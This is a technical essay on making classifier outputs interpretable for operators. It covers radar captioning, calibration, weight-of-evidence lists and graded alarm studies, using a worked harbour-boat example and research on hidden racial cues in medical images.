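Rotors and limbs produce repeating patterns in a spectrogram. A two-bladed rotor turning 100 times a second returns 200 flashes a second from its approaching blades. A tenth of a second of data gives this rate to within about 10 flashes a second, or 5%. To convert the flash rate to a rotation rate, the operator must know the number of blades, since a three-bladed rotor turning 67 times a second would flash about as often. A walker takes about two steps a second, so measuring the stride takes several seconds of data.

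### The harbour alert in two versions

With these assumptions, the alert could appear in either of two forms.

| Version | What the controller reads |
|---|---|
| Label | Small boat, 94% |
| Quantities | Length along beam 5 ± 3 m; speed 0.0 ± 0.1 m/s; strong reflectors 2 ± 1 |

The speed margin is twice the typical error, which should cover about 95% of measurements. The length margin is one distance cell.

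The quantities give the controller something to check. A buoy would also be short and stationary, so the controller could look for one on the chart. They could test the speed calculation on the ferry, whose own instruments give its true speed. But the false echo from a large moored ship would also have zero speed, so the controller still needs the radar picture.

These figures also do not explain the classifier's output. In the harbour example, the classifier depends almost entirely on persistence, so all three figures could be accurate and have almost no effect on the alert. The display would need to add "echo present on 19 of 20 turns" and identify it as the main reason. Alternatively, engineers could build a classifier that receives only the displayed quantities. The controller would then see everything the classifier could have used, but the classifier would probably miss patterns that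 a larger model could find.

### Captions from inside a people counter

Ott and colleagues believe untrained users can't decipher heat maps over radar images, so they connected a text generator to a classifier that counts up to five people in a room. The generator is meant to write descriptions such as "three people sitting", which are hard to produce with formulas.

The classifier receives two range-Doppler maps, one for large movements and one for small ones such as breathing. A convolutional network turns them into a short list of numbers called a latent vector. A final layer converts this vector into a count, and a text decoder uses the same vector to produce a caption.

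The researchers first trained the decoder on reviews from websites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor. A text encoder turned a deliberately damaged sentence into a vector, and the decoder had to restore the original. A discriminator pushed the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution, which helps similar vectors produce similar sentences. The researchers then replaced the text encoder with the radar classifier and trained the system on

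L = L_cls + L_rec − λL_adv.

L_cls is the counting error, and L_rec is the error in reproducing a human description of the scene. L_adv, weighted by λ, is the discriminator's error in distinguishing the classifier's vectors from vectors drawn at random from a bell curve. The software prevents L_rec from adjusting the classifier, so learning to write captions can't change the count.

The system was trained on 300,000 frames, about eight hours of recordings from six offices, and tested on another 90,000. Its accuracy was 98.3%, the same as a classifier without the text system. But the data were split by recording, not by room, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work in a new office. Each recording also had only one description, so if a sitting person briefly stood up, they would still count as sitting.

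The captions were much weaker than the counts. They scored 30.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a caption shares with the human description. The score doesn't reliably show whether a caption is correct. If the correct description is "three people sitting", "five people sitting" scores 67 because two of its three words match. Giving the discriminator far too much weight still produced a score of 30.57, which Ott and colleagues attribute to simple words like "people" that appear in every description.

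They published six examples in which three people were present and the classifier gave the wrong count.

| People present | Caption | Classifier's count |
|---|---|---|
| three sitting | four walking | 4 |
| three sitting | three sitting | 4 |
| three sitting | four walking | 5 |
| three walking | five walking | 5 |
| three sitting | five sitting | 5 |
| three sitting | person sitting and walking | 5 |

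The caption agrees with the classifier's count in three of the six examples. Ott and colleagues say that the two usually agree and that this agreement reveals the classifier's reasoning. In the second example, however, the latent vector evidently contained enough information for the correct count, but the final layer still output four. The caption and the count are both computed from this vector but can depend on different parts of it. A mismatch could be a useful warning to an operator, but agreement is weaker evidence because an error in the shared vector can affect both outputs.

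Some newer systems use large language models to interpret radar data. *Can Language Models Understand mmWave Data?*, a 2026 benchmark, writes out each radar point's position, Doppler value and intensity, and asks a language model about the person's movement. This lets an engineer read exactly what the model received. But giving the model text may reduce the quality of its output. *Teaching Foundation Models to Read mmWave* (2026) reports that its model, which receives radar data as learned internal codes, wrote better captions than systems given written descriptions of the data.

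### Answering questions about vehicles

In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2025) adapted a general vision-language model using 3,112 radar images of 11 target types. They froze the original model and trained only 4.2 million added parameters, about 0.06% of the total. On 2,778 images taken from a slightly different angle, the model's captions were correct 97.7% of the time, averaged over three training runs.

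The researchers used one fixed caption for each vehicle type, such as "BTR-70, a wheeled amphibious armored personnel carrier". The model's captions almost always matched one of these word for word, even when it chose the wrong one. If it mistook a BMP-2, which runs on tracks, for a BTR-70, it would also describe the vehicle as wheeled. The word "wheeled" is therefore not separate evidence for the identification. When the researchers asked the model whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it nearly always repeated a caption.

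In an earlier experiment that used only vehicle names, the BMP-2 and BTR-70 caused the most errors. Ramirez and colleagues suspect the image files, because these were the only two types they had converted to JPEG with a separate program, and the model may have learned traces of the compression. A caption about wheels and armour would not reveal this. They propose using one lossless format for every image and having the model describe a vehicle before naming it, so that the description can influence the identification.

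A follow-up paper, *SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026), gave the model a library of known examples. For each new image, the software retrieves similar images and the known dimensions of the vehicles in them. The system estimated vehicle length with an average error of 7.9 cm, although the radar resolves only about 30 cm. It also estimated weight, which no radar image can measure directly, with an average error of 0.43 tonnes. The system is almost certainly recognising the vehicle type and supplying its known figures. An operator should see these estimates labelled "typical for this type", because a tank with extra equipment on the back would probably get the standard length.

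The system identified the vehicle correctly 99.2% of the time, but the height estimates were off by 80 cm on average, worse than the 44 cm error from random guesses based on how common each vehicle was.

The retrieved examples may help an analyst make a comparison, but the display shouldn't present them as the reason for the identification. The closest example was the right type for only 77.7% of images, so for at least a fifth of them the system gave the right answer even though its closest example showed a different type. The model was already 99.0% accurate without the library.

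General-purpose models are less dependable on radar images. Without radar-specific training, GLM-5.3-flash and GPT-6.1-sol scored about 50% at best on counting questions in *XLSAR-Bench* (2026). A number in such a model's answer, however fluent, may be much less reliable than one from a dedicated detector.

### Which image do GeoNLI's answers use?

*GeoNLI* uses the EarthMind model to write captions and answer questions. EarthMind can process SAR directly by padding one or two radar channels into a three-channel image. INSAIT, the institute that announced EarthMind, also says it answers questions from radar data. GeoNLI's SAR-to-optical translator is a separate diffusion model.

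The paper doesn't specify whether EarthMind receives the original radar image or its translation, so GeoNLI's answers about radar could be based on either. The paper describes the translation as optional, and its published scores come from optical images, so they don't show which version EarthMind uses. Developers could find out by removing a ship from only the translated image and asking for the count again. If the count changes, the answer depends on the translation. Every answer should also have a label identifying the image it is based on.

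GeoNLI can also mistake a photograph for a radar image, because it classifies an image as SAR if the image meets any one of several rules. Each added rule makes this mistake more likely, although the paper argues that using several rules makes it unlikely. One rule is met when the square of the average brightness divided by the variance is below 8. A photograph with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 40 gives 100² / 40² = 6.25, so GeoNLI would treat it as radar. If translation then starts automatically, the operator could receive answers about a generated version of the photograph.

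A question can also introduce false evidence. One of GeoNLI's tools for locating objects uses an image generator to draw a red box around whatever the user named. In a published example, the generator could not find the object and added one to the picture. GeoNLI reduces this problem by comparing the results of seven methods.

### Testing what a sentence is based on

A sentence on a display might describe the scene, report what affected the model's output, or justify a conclusion after the model has reached it. Sheh and Monteath call the last a rationalisation. The wording can be the same in all three cases, so developers need to test how the sentence responds to changes.

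| Purpose of the text | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene | "Three people are sitting" | Have one person get up and walk. The sentence should change correctly, even if the classifier's count is wrong. |
| Report what affected the output | "The echo's persistence raised the boat probability" | Make the echo less persistent. The probability should fall, and the sentence should reflect the change. |
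| Justify a conclusion afterwards | "This is a boat because its echo is compact" | Keep the signal the same but give the text generator the label "buoy". If it produces equally fluent reasons for a buoy, the text is a justification. |

In the harbour example, a developer could remove the echo from 10 of the 19 turns in which it appeared. The text should then change to "9 of 20". If it does but the boat probability stays the same, the text describes the signal accurately but doesn't explain the output. The text doesn't reflect the evidence if it still gives the old count after the probability falls.

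As with heat maps, the altered signal needs to be realistic. For Ott and colleagues' radar, a developer could make a person's echo appear to approach at 1 metre per second by adding about 56 degrees of phase from each chirp to the next, only at that person's distance. The caption should then stop describing the person as sitting. The altered echo has the right speed but lacks the limb movements of a real walker, so recordings of people standing up and walking would be a better final test.

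A simpler check is to remove the sensor data. *Teaching Foundation Models to Read mmWave* compares its radar model with a text-only version, which performed substantially worse. This suggests that the captions depend on the radar overall, but an individual sentence could still come from patterns the model learned in training rather than from the radar signal.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a deletion test of the attributions behind its explanations. The test replaced the one to five most important features with realistic values from the training data. It covered the attribution scores but not the sentences that a language model later wrote about them.

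### Chat and dashboard explanations

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people made better decisions when they could ask questions in ordinary language. Their data came from drones' network traffic and flight measurements, not radar, so the results apply to sensor displays only by analogy. The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning. The researchers divided them evenly into three groups: one saw only the AI's verdict, one had a dashboard and one had a chat interface.

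The dashboard showed attributions, general trends, changes that would alter the verdict, and a tool for trying different values. The chat used the same methods, but a language model, Llama 3.1, chose which to run and summarised the result. Participants checked 20 alerts, 14 of which the AI had judged correctly. They gave an answer before and after using the interface.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
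|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Trust was almost identical for the chat (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20), and participants rated the chat slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90). But when the AI's advice was wrong, people using the chat kept a correct answer only 11% of the time. Their overall accuracy was close to the 70% they would have reached by accepting every AI verdict.

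The paper tests for differences across all three groups but does not compare the chat with the dashboard directly, so the lower figure for the chat could be partly chance. The significance results for reliance also look too strong. If each of the 57 people counts once, the published averages and spreads suggest a test statistic of roughly 10 for keeping a correct answer, but the paper reports 38. The researchers may have treated several results from the same person as independent. A value of 10 would still be significant, but by the same rough calculation the improvement in accepting correct advice would not be.

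Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier for users to accept wrong advice without checking the data. They propose requiring users to link the AI's claim to a specific trend in the evidence before confirming an action. In the harbour, the system could require the controller to select the echo on the radar picture before it accepts the response, provided this leaves enough time to call the ferry.

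## Stating how strong the evidence is

A controller who reads "small boat, 94%" will probably assume that about 94 of every 100 such reports are correct. The true share could be far lower, because it depends on how common small boats are, and classifier scores often don't reflect that.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose the harbour software follows 10,000 tracks in a month. A track is an echo that the software has matched from one turn of the antenna to the next. One track in 100 is a boat (the base rate), and the others are buoys, waves and false echoes. The classifier raises an alarm for 95% of the boats and 5% of the other tracks. These figures, like the rest of the harbour example, are invented.

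Of the 100 boats, 95 trigger an alarm, but so do 495 of the other 9,900 tracks. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are true. This percentage is the alarm's positive predictive value.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an alarm is for a boat than for anything else, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the odds of a boat before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it:

(1/99) × 19 = 0.19,

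which is the same 16%, expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio stays at 19 as long as the classifier keeps its detection and false alarm rates. The positive predictive value also changes with the number of boats on the water.

| Share of tracks that are boats | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

A label such as "95% detection" would therefore look the same on a busy summer weekend and a winter night, although the chance that an alarm is true differs greatly between them. Bad weather can also change the likelihood ratio. If rough water doubles the false alarm rate to 10%, the ratio falls to 9.5, and at a base rate of 1 in 100 only 9% of alarms are true.

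An alarm can justify a call even when its positive predictive value is low. With the costs assumed earlier, a call is worthwhile whenever the probability of a boat is above about 0.5%. Every row of the table exceeds that threshold, including the one in which 98% of alarms are false. With a likelihood ratio of 19, an alarm fails to justify a call only when fewer than about one track in 3,800 is a boat.

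### Why a score of 94% may mean 14%

Training pushes a classifier's raw score towards 1 for boats and towards 0 for everything else. The score doesn't necessarily match how often signals with that score come from boats, even though it looks like a probability.

A common reason a model's score overstates the probability of a boat is the mix of training examples. Real recordings contain few boats, so engineers often train on equal numbers of boats and other tracks. A score of 94% corresponds to odds of 0.94 / 0.06 = 15.7. In the training data, the odds before seeing the echo were 1, so the echo raised them by a factor of 15.7. In the harbour, the odds start at 1/99, so the same echo raises them to 15.7 / 99 = 0.16, a probability of 14%.

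This correction assumes that the scores were right for the training data, but they often aren't. Large neural networks tend to produce scores too close to 0 or 1, partly because training can keep pushing scores towards those extremes after the network classifies nearly every example correctly.

A display is calibrated if the probabilities it shows match how often the conclusion is true. To check this, engineers collect harbour tracks that people later identified, group them by score, and count the boats in each group. If 56 of the 400 tracks that scored around 94% were boats, the display should show 14% for that score.

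Recalibration replaces the raw score with a value from a curve fitted to such results. A method called Platt scaling uses

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))),

where s is the network's score before the final step that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Software chooses a and b so that p fits the known outcomes as well as possible. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores back towards the middle, and b shifts all the scores, which can correct for the base rate. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can rise but never fall. It can follow more complicated errors but needs more data. Neither method reverses the order of two tracks, so recalibration can't make a classifier better at telling boats from waves.

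The main difficulty is finding enough boats. At a base rate of 1%, engineers must identify 10,000 tracks to get 100 boats. Even a group of 400 tracks leaves a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either side of the 14% estimate, so it would be fairer to display "about 1 in 7" than "14.0%".

Good calibration on average can also hide large errors. Tracks with the same score might be boats 30% of the time in calm water and 3% of the time in a storm, so engineers need to check calibration separately for each condition. If 1% of all tracks in the harbour were boats, a display that showed 1% for every track would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help operators tell which tracks were boats.

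### Listing the reasons for and against

A calibrated probability doesn't show the controller which evidence produced it. A display can show this by listing each reason with its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Because likelihood ratios are combined by multiplying, their logarithms can be added to give a total. Ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the weight in decibans, a unit that works like the decibel. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and a negative weight counts against the conclusion.

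| Item | Ratio | Weight (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds (1 track in 100 is a boat) | 1/99 | −20 |
| Echo present on 19 of 20 turns | 50 | +17 |
| Speed close to zero | 2 | +3 |
| Large moored ship at the same distance | 1/4 | −6 |
| Total | 0.25 | −6 |

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of 20%. The list shows the evidence against the conclusion, unlike a Grad-CAM heat map, which leaves negative contributions blank. It also lets the controller correct a mistake. If they know that the moored ship left an hour ago, they can remove the line about that ship, and the probability rises to 50%.

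Adding the weights gives the right total only if the reasons are independent, meaning that once we know whether the track is a boat, one reason doesn't make another more likely. They may not be independent here, because most things that return an echo from the same place for 19 turns are stationary, so the speed may repeat what the persistence already showed. If the speed adds nothing new, the total is −9 and the probability is 11%. Two sensors that react to the same disturbance can cause the same double counting.

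The weight of each piece of evidence also depends on the alternative being considered. A persistent echo is strong evidence that an object is a boat rather than a wave, but almost no evidence that it is a boat rather than a buoy, because boats and buoys both return persistent echoes. A useful list of evidence would name the alternative or give a separate column of weights for each likely one.

Engineers can calculate the weights from past tracks, which shows what the measurement supports, or from the classifier's outputs, which shows how the classifier behaves. If the classifier does not account for moored ships, the second method would leave the −6 off the list, and an operator could easily mistake that list for a complete account of the evidence.

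*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to explain software that infers what someone is trying to do from their actions. The explanation is the observation with the greatest weight. In a puzzle game, these explanations agreed with people's own in over 73% of scenarios. Alshehri and colleagues also tested the method on decisions about illegal fishing, a task much closer to the harbour case, and report that it supported people better than the baselines.

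A single observation is quick to read, but in the harbour case that observation would be the echo's persistence, so the controller would not see the moored ship. The software also answers "why not" questions, and the answers might reveal the ship to a controller who thought to ask.

### When people stop answering

People who have experienced many false alarms tend to ignore later alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) cites experiments in which people responded slowly or not at all when fewer than half the alarms were true. For the harbour alarm, the share is 16%, far below that level.

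Many people answer roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be true, rather than giving up on the alarm entirely. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the proportion of participants who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were true) rose from 50% to 90%.

Matching the response rate in this way would be dangerous in the harbour. A controller who answered a random 16% of the alarms would make no call for about 80 of the 95 boats the classifier detected. But answering every alarm would mean 495 needless calls a month, about 16 a day, and the ferry crews may stop responding.

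Treating all 590 alarms alike also discards information. Some tracks barely cross the classifier's threshold while others score far above it, and the likelihood ratio of 19 is an average over both. A graded alarm keeps some of this information with several levels, such as yellow for a possible event and red for a probable one.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). In their experiment, people responded to alerts while keeping a moving cursor on target. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that grading the alerts helped people respond to them when the cursor task was difficult, but did not improve performance on the cursor task itself.

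### Two, three or four levels

Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people answered about 70% of the alerts from an ordinary alarm system, 43% of which were true. A graded version split the same alerts into red alarms, 88% of them true, and yellow warnings, 29% of them true. People answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts overall, but those alerts were mostly false.

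The 2014 experiment tested whether a further level would help. The participants were 44 master's students working in a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which involved subtracting three-digit numbers, while an automatic system checked about six containers a minute. When the system raised an alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other data about it.

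Each student used one of three systems, which had two, three or four levels, including the green light for "ok". All three were equally good at telling the faulty containers, 30% of the total, from the sound ones. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them how often each kind of alert was true. In the test, 68 of the 100 containers set off an alert.

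| System | Alert | Number | Share true | Average answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

We can estimate from these figures how many wrong decisions the students made. The students could not tell a true alert from a false one of the same colour, so the alerts they answered should have been true about as often as the ones they ignored. With two levels, the expected errors are 38 × 0.57 = 22 needless repairs and 30 × 0.43 = 13 missed faults. The same calculation for the other systems gives the rest of this table. The last column shows the fewest errors anyone could expect to make with each system.

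| System | Needless repairs | Missed faults | Total errors | Ideal responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 22 | 13 | 35 | 29 |
| Three levels | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Four levels | 9 | 9 | 18 | 17 |

The students lost two points for either kind of error, so an ideal responder would answer an alert only if it was more likely to be true than false. With two levels, such a responder would have ignored every alert and made fewer errors than the students did.

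With three levels, the ideal responder answers the red alerts and ignores the yellow ones. The fourth level doesn't improve the ideal responder's results, because the amber alerts it separates out are true exactly half the time, so answering them produces as many errors as ignoring them. But adding it brought the students' decisions much closer to the best possible, perhaps because a yellow warning that was true only 18% of the time was easy to dismiss.

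This depends on the two errors being equally serious. If a missed fault had been twice as serious as a needless repair, the ideal responder would have responded to the amber alerts, and the fourth level would have reduced the expected loss from 32 to 23, where a needless repair counts as a loss of 1.

In the measured results, the students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three alarm levels than with two, and fewer again with four. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The estimates in the table suggest that missed faults also fell slightly, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems. They point out that misses are the more dangerous errors. The graded alarms also did not help the students order chemicals better.

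Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the result. The students with four levels answered most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated yellow like green and amber like red. The system would then have worked like an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold, and the improvement would have come from the threshold rather than the number of levels.

### A stricter alarm with only two levels

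Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a two-level alarm that sounded only for what had been red and amber alerts. About 69% of its alarms were true. The experiment used the same simulated plant and had usable data from 59 participants.

People using the stricter alarm missed significantly fewer faults than those using any other system, even though the alarm itself failed to signal more of them. Based on the 2014 figures, it would have failed to signal about 7 of the 30 faulty containers. The original two-level alarm would have failed to signal only one, but people ignored about 13 that it did signal.

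People again separated faulty containers from sound ones better with the four-level system than with the original two-level alarm. But 10 of its 14 users ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, which supports the explanation that they were simplifying the system. Unlike in 2014, the three-level system showed no significant improvement over the original.

Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would accept an alarm designed to miss more real events, since they could be held responsible for the consequences. They recommend four levels as a compromise. They also argue that a stricter threshold may be safer in medicine than it sounds, because a patient who is getting worse will usually cross it a little later.

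Whether a stricter system would be safer in the harbour depends on how many alarms the controller answers. Suppose the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for boats and one for everything else. Raising the alarm threshold until 69% of alarms are true would then reduce detection from 95% of boats to about 72%. For every 10,000 tracks, false alarms would fall from 495 to about 32, but missed boats would rise from 5 to about 28. Assuming the controller answers every alarm from the stricter system, it would prevent more collisions only if the controller would have answered fewer than about three-quarters of the original system's alarms. The students answered 56%, but a controller who has seen a collision might answer nearly all of them.

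### Graded alerts in the cockpit

Experiments with student pilots found much less benefit. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes four experiments in which pilots, helped by an imperfect alert, watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close while also working on another task. The ordinary alert had one warning for a conflict, and the graded version added a milder one for borderline cases, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic traffic".

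Graded alerts never improved pilots' performance on their other task, although Colcombe had expected the milder alert to let them finish what they were doing before they looked at the traffic. In the first experiment, where the other task was keeping a cursor on target with a joystick, the average tracking error was 282 with graded alerts and 265 with ordinary ones. Graded alerts also slowed pilots' responses in two of the four experiments, by 1.4 seconds in the last. They improved conflict detection in one experiment, but only when the alerts were spoken, and made it worse in another when the tracking task was difficult.

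The second experiment used a lower threshold, which raised false alarms from 10 to 16 and reduced missed conflicts from 10 to 4. Colcombe writes in her abstract that more false alarms harmed performance on the other task and that graded alerts did not prevent this harm. But in her discussion, and in the 2007 article with Wickens, she reports that tracking improved with the lower threshold. The average error fell from 274 to 245, probably because pilots no longer had to watch as closely for conflicts the alert had missed. They also became much better at distinguishing conflicts from safe passes, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain.

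The lower threshold did slow pilots' responses when tracking was easy. The slowdown appeared mainly with graded alerts, although that difference was only marginally significant. Grading the alerts therefore did not prevent the extra false alarms from slowing pilots down.

These results conflict with those from the chemical plant less than they seem to. The pilots could see the aircraft on the display and judge for themselves, whereas the students had only the alert. About 70% of the alerts were true even at the lower threshold, so grading the alerts had little cry-wolf effect to reduce. The first two experiments also had only 12 pilots each. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their support for low thresholds to systems, like the harbour's, in which well under half the alerts are true.

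### Setting the levels by what the operator should do

The students were right to ignore yellow warnings that were true 18% of the time, because responding to a false warning was as bad for them as ignoring a true one. In the harbour, a 16% chance of a boat is more than enough reason to call. Copying the yellow light from the chemical plant could therefore lead the controller to ignore real boats.

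Levels are more useful if each one corresponds to a different action. Suppose a collision is 200 times as bad as slowing the ferry needlessly, and a needless radio warning is only a tenth as bad. Slowing the ferry always prevents a collision, while a warning does so 80% of the time. The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. If p is the probability that a boat is there, the expected loss is 200p for doing nothing, 40p + 0.1(1 − p) for a warning, and 1 − p for slowing the ferry.

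| Probability of a boat | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | Do nothing |
| 0.06% to 2.2% | Pass on a warning |
| Above 2.2% | Tell the ferry to slow down or turn |

The display could then label its levels "warn ferry" and "slow ferry" instead of "possible boat" and "probable boat". Such labels would make it harder to mistake the lower level for permission to do nothing, but none of these experiments tested them.

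The levels would also have to change with the base rate. When one track in 100 is a boat, the ferry should slow down for an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19. On a winter night when only one track in 1,000 is a boat, the same alarm means a 1.9% probability that the track is a boat, which calls only for a warning.

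## Checking evidence that no display makes visible

A list of weighted reasons works only if someone can name the reasons. Sometimes the measurement is on the screen and a heat map marks the part the model used, but an expert still sees nothing there. The best-studied case is in medical imaging, where models learned something about patients that radiologists apparently can't see in the same images.

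### Predicting race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social category rather than a biological one. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, and 0.81 on mammograms.

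The researchers then tried to find the cue by taking information away. The results below come from several chest X-ray datasets.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray at 160 × 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | about 0.95 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-ray with the regions marked by heat maps hidden | 0.67 or more |
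| No image, only age, sex, disease and build | about 0.65 |
| No image, only body-mass index | 0.55 |

Hiding the marked regions hurt the models' performance, so the heat maps had marked information the models used. But plenty of information remained elsewhere in the images, so an operator would have no particular place to look for the evidence. In most cases, the models performed almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They also kept working when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, which left images that the team's radiologists could not even recognise as X-rays.

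One result fits the paper's conclusions less well. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, and the main text doesn't discuss the drop. It may have happened because balancing the data left fewer images to learn from, but disease could also explain more than the other tests suggest.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a model with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging. The radiologists guessed the race of 480 patients from their X-rays and did only marginally better than chance. The model had never been trained to predict race, yet a simple classifier added to its internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists had no practice at the task, so the result doesn't prove that people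 could never learn it.

AuntMinnie's *Is radiology AI technology racist?* quotes researchers' warning that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the data available to the model.

### What the cues might be

Some later work suggests that AI recognises race partly from the way hospitals take x-rays. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues discarded every shape and kept only the number of pixels at each grey level. Their best model still reached an AUC of 0.77. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links this recognition partly to technical settings, such as the position from which the machine takes the image, and reports that correcting for them reduced missed diagnoses in underserved groups.

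*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar result for heart ultrasound. Models predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the models were probably predicting other characteristics that differ between the groups. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to describe differences between sets of X-rays, and it also pointed to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. This is weak support, because the system's top answer scored only 47% on a benchmark with known differences.

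Differences between machines are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that their models still worked when all the images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. In skin samples, by contrast, pigmentation is a plausible cue. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes earlier tests that traced part of the signal to the outer layer of skin. Models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, as Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues report in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025).

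A model can learn race from an image, but that doesn't mean a disease classifier uses it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) stress this distinction in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, citing research, including *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, in which classifiers for a single disease held about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs. If so, the classifiers had learned to use race only slightly, if at all.

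Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove information about race from their own disease classifier by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. On data from another hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On data from the original hospital, cropping did not affect race prediction. An engineer can therefore weaken a cue without knowing what it is, but has to check the result on data from a new source.

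### Exaggerating the difference until people can see it

A generative model can sometimes make a hidden cue visible. Software uses the model to alter an image until the classifier's output changes, then amplifies the alteration. The altered image, called a counterfactual, shows how the same patient might look if one feature were different.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this for eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They first trained a classifier and continued only if its AUC was above about 0.8, because there is little point in explaining a model that has learned almost nothing. They then trained an image generator, called StylEx, to redraw each image so that it looked like the original and got the same output from the classifier. This trains the generator to preserve details that matter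 to the classifier, even those whose absence a person would not notice.

StylEx describes each image with a list of numbers, s, each of which controls some aspect of its appearance. The software shifts one number at a time and measures

Δᵢ = C(G(s + kσᵢeᵢ)) − C(G(s)),

where σᵢ is how much number i normally varies, k sets the size of the shift, and eᵢ means that only number i changes. The software keeps the numbers that most often move the classifier's output by more than 0.15 and discards any that push it in opposite directions on different images. It then draws each image with the feature turned up and turned down.

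Suppose the cue is a patch that is brighter in one group by two grey levels out of 256. Nobody would notice it. If the difference were amplified ten times, a viewer flicking between the two versions could see the patch brighten. The viewer also needs to know how much the difference was amplified, or they may look for the exaggerated version in a real image and wrongly conclude that the cue is absent.

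In the last step, people review the changes. Lang and colleagues assembled a panel of medical specialists, engineers and social scientists, who described each change and suggested why it might help the classifier. Some answers were reassuring, such as the one for cataracts, where the software had drawn the spokes in the lens that eye doctors already look for.

Other answers revealed problems. A classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave higher scores when the generator added eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. In chest X-rays, one feature linked to predictions of race was more prominent bones. Gichoya and colleagues had found that models could still predict race when bone density was hidden, so bones may be one of several cues that can replace each other.

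### Why the result is a hypothesis

The generator shows that a change in the picture goes with a change in the output. People still have to identify the change, and they can get it wrong. Lang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about one of the clearest features, the exposure of chest X-rays. The abstract links a prediction of "abnormal" to underexposure, while the results section links it to overexposed, darker images. The panel couldn't interpret some other features.

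A generator can also change several things at once. If eyeliner usually comes with mascara in the training photographs, turning up one may turn up the other, and the panel may name only the more obvious one. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a rival method, criticises StylEx for often changing the organ's shape as well. The classifier's response to such an image may be weak evidence about real patients.

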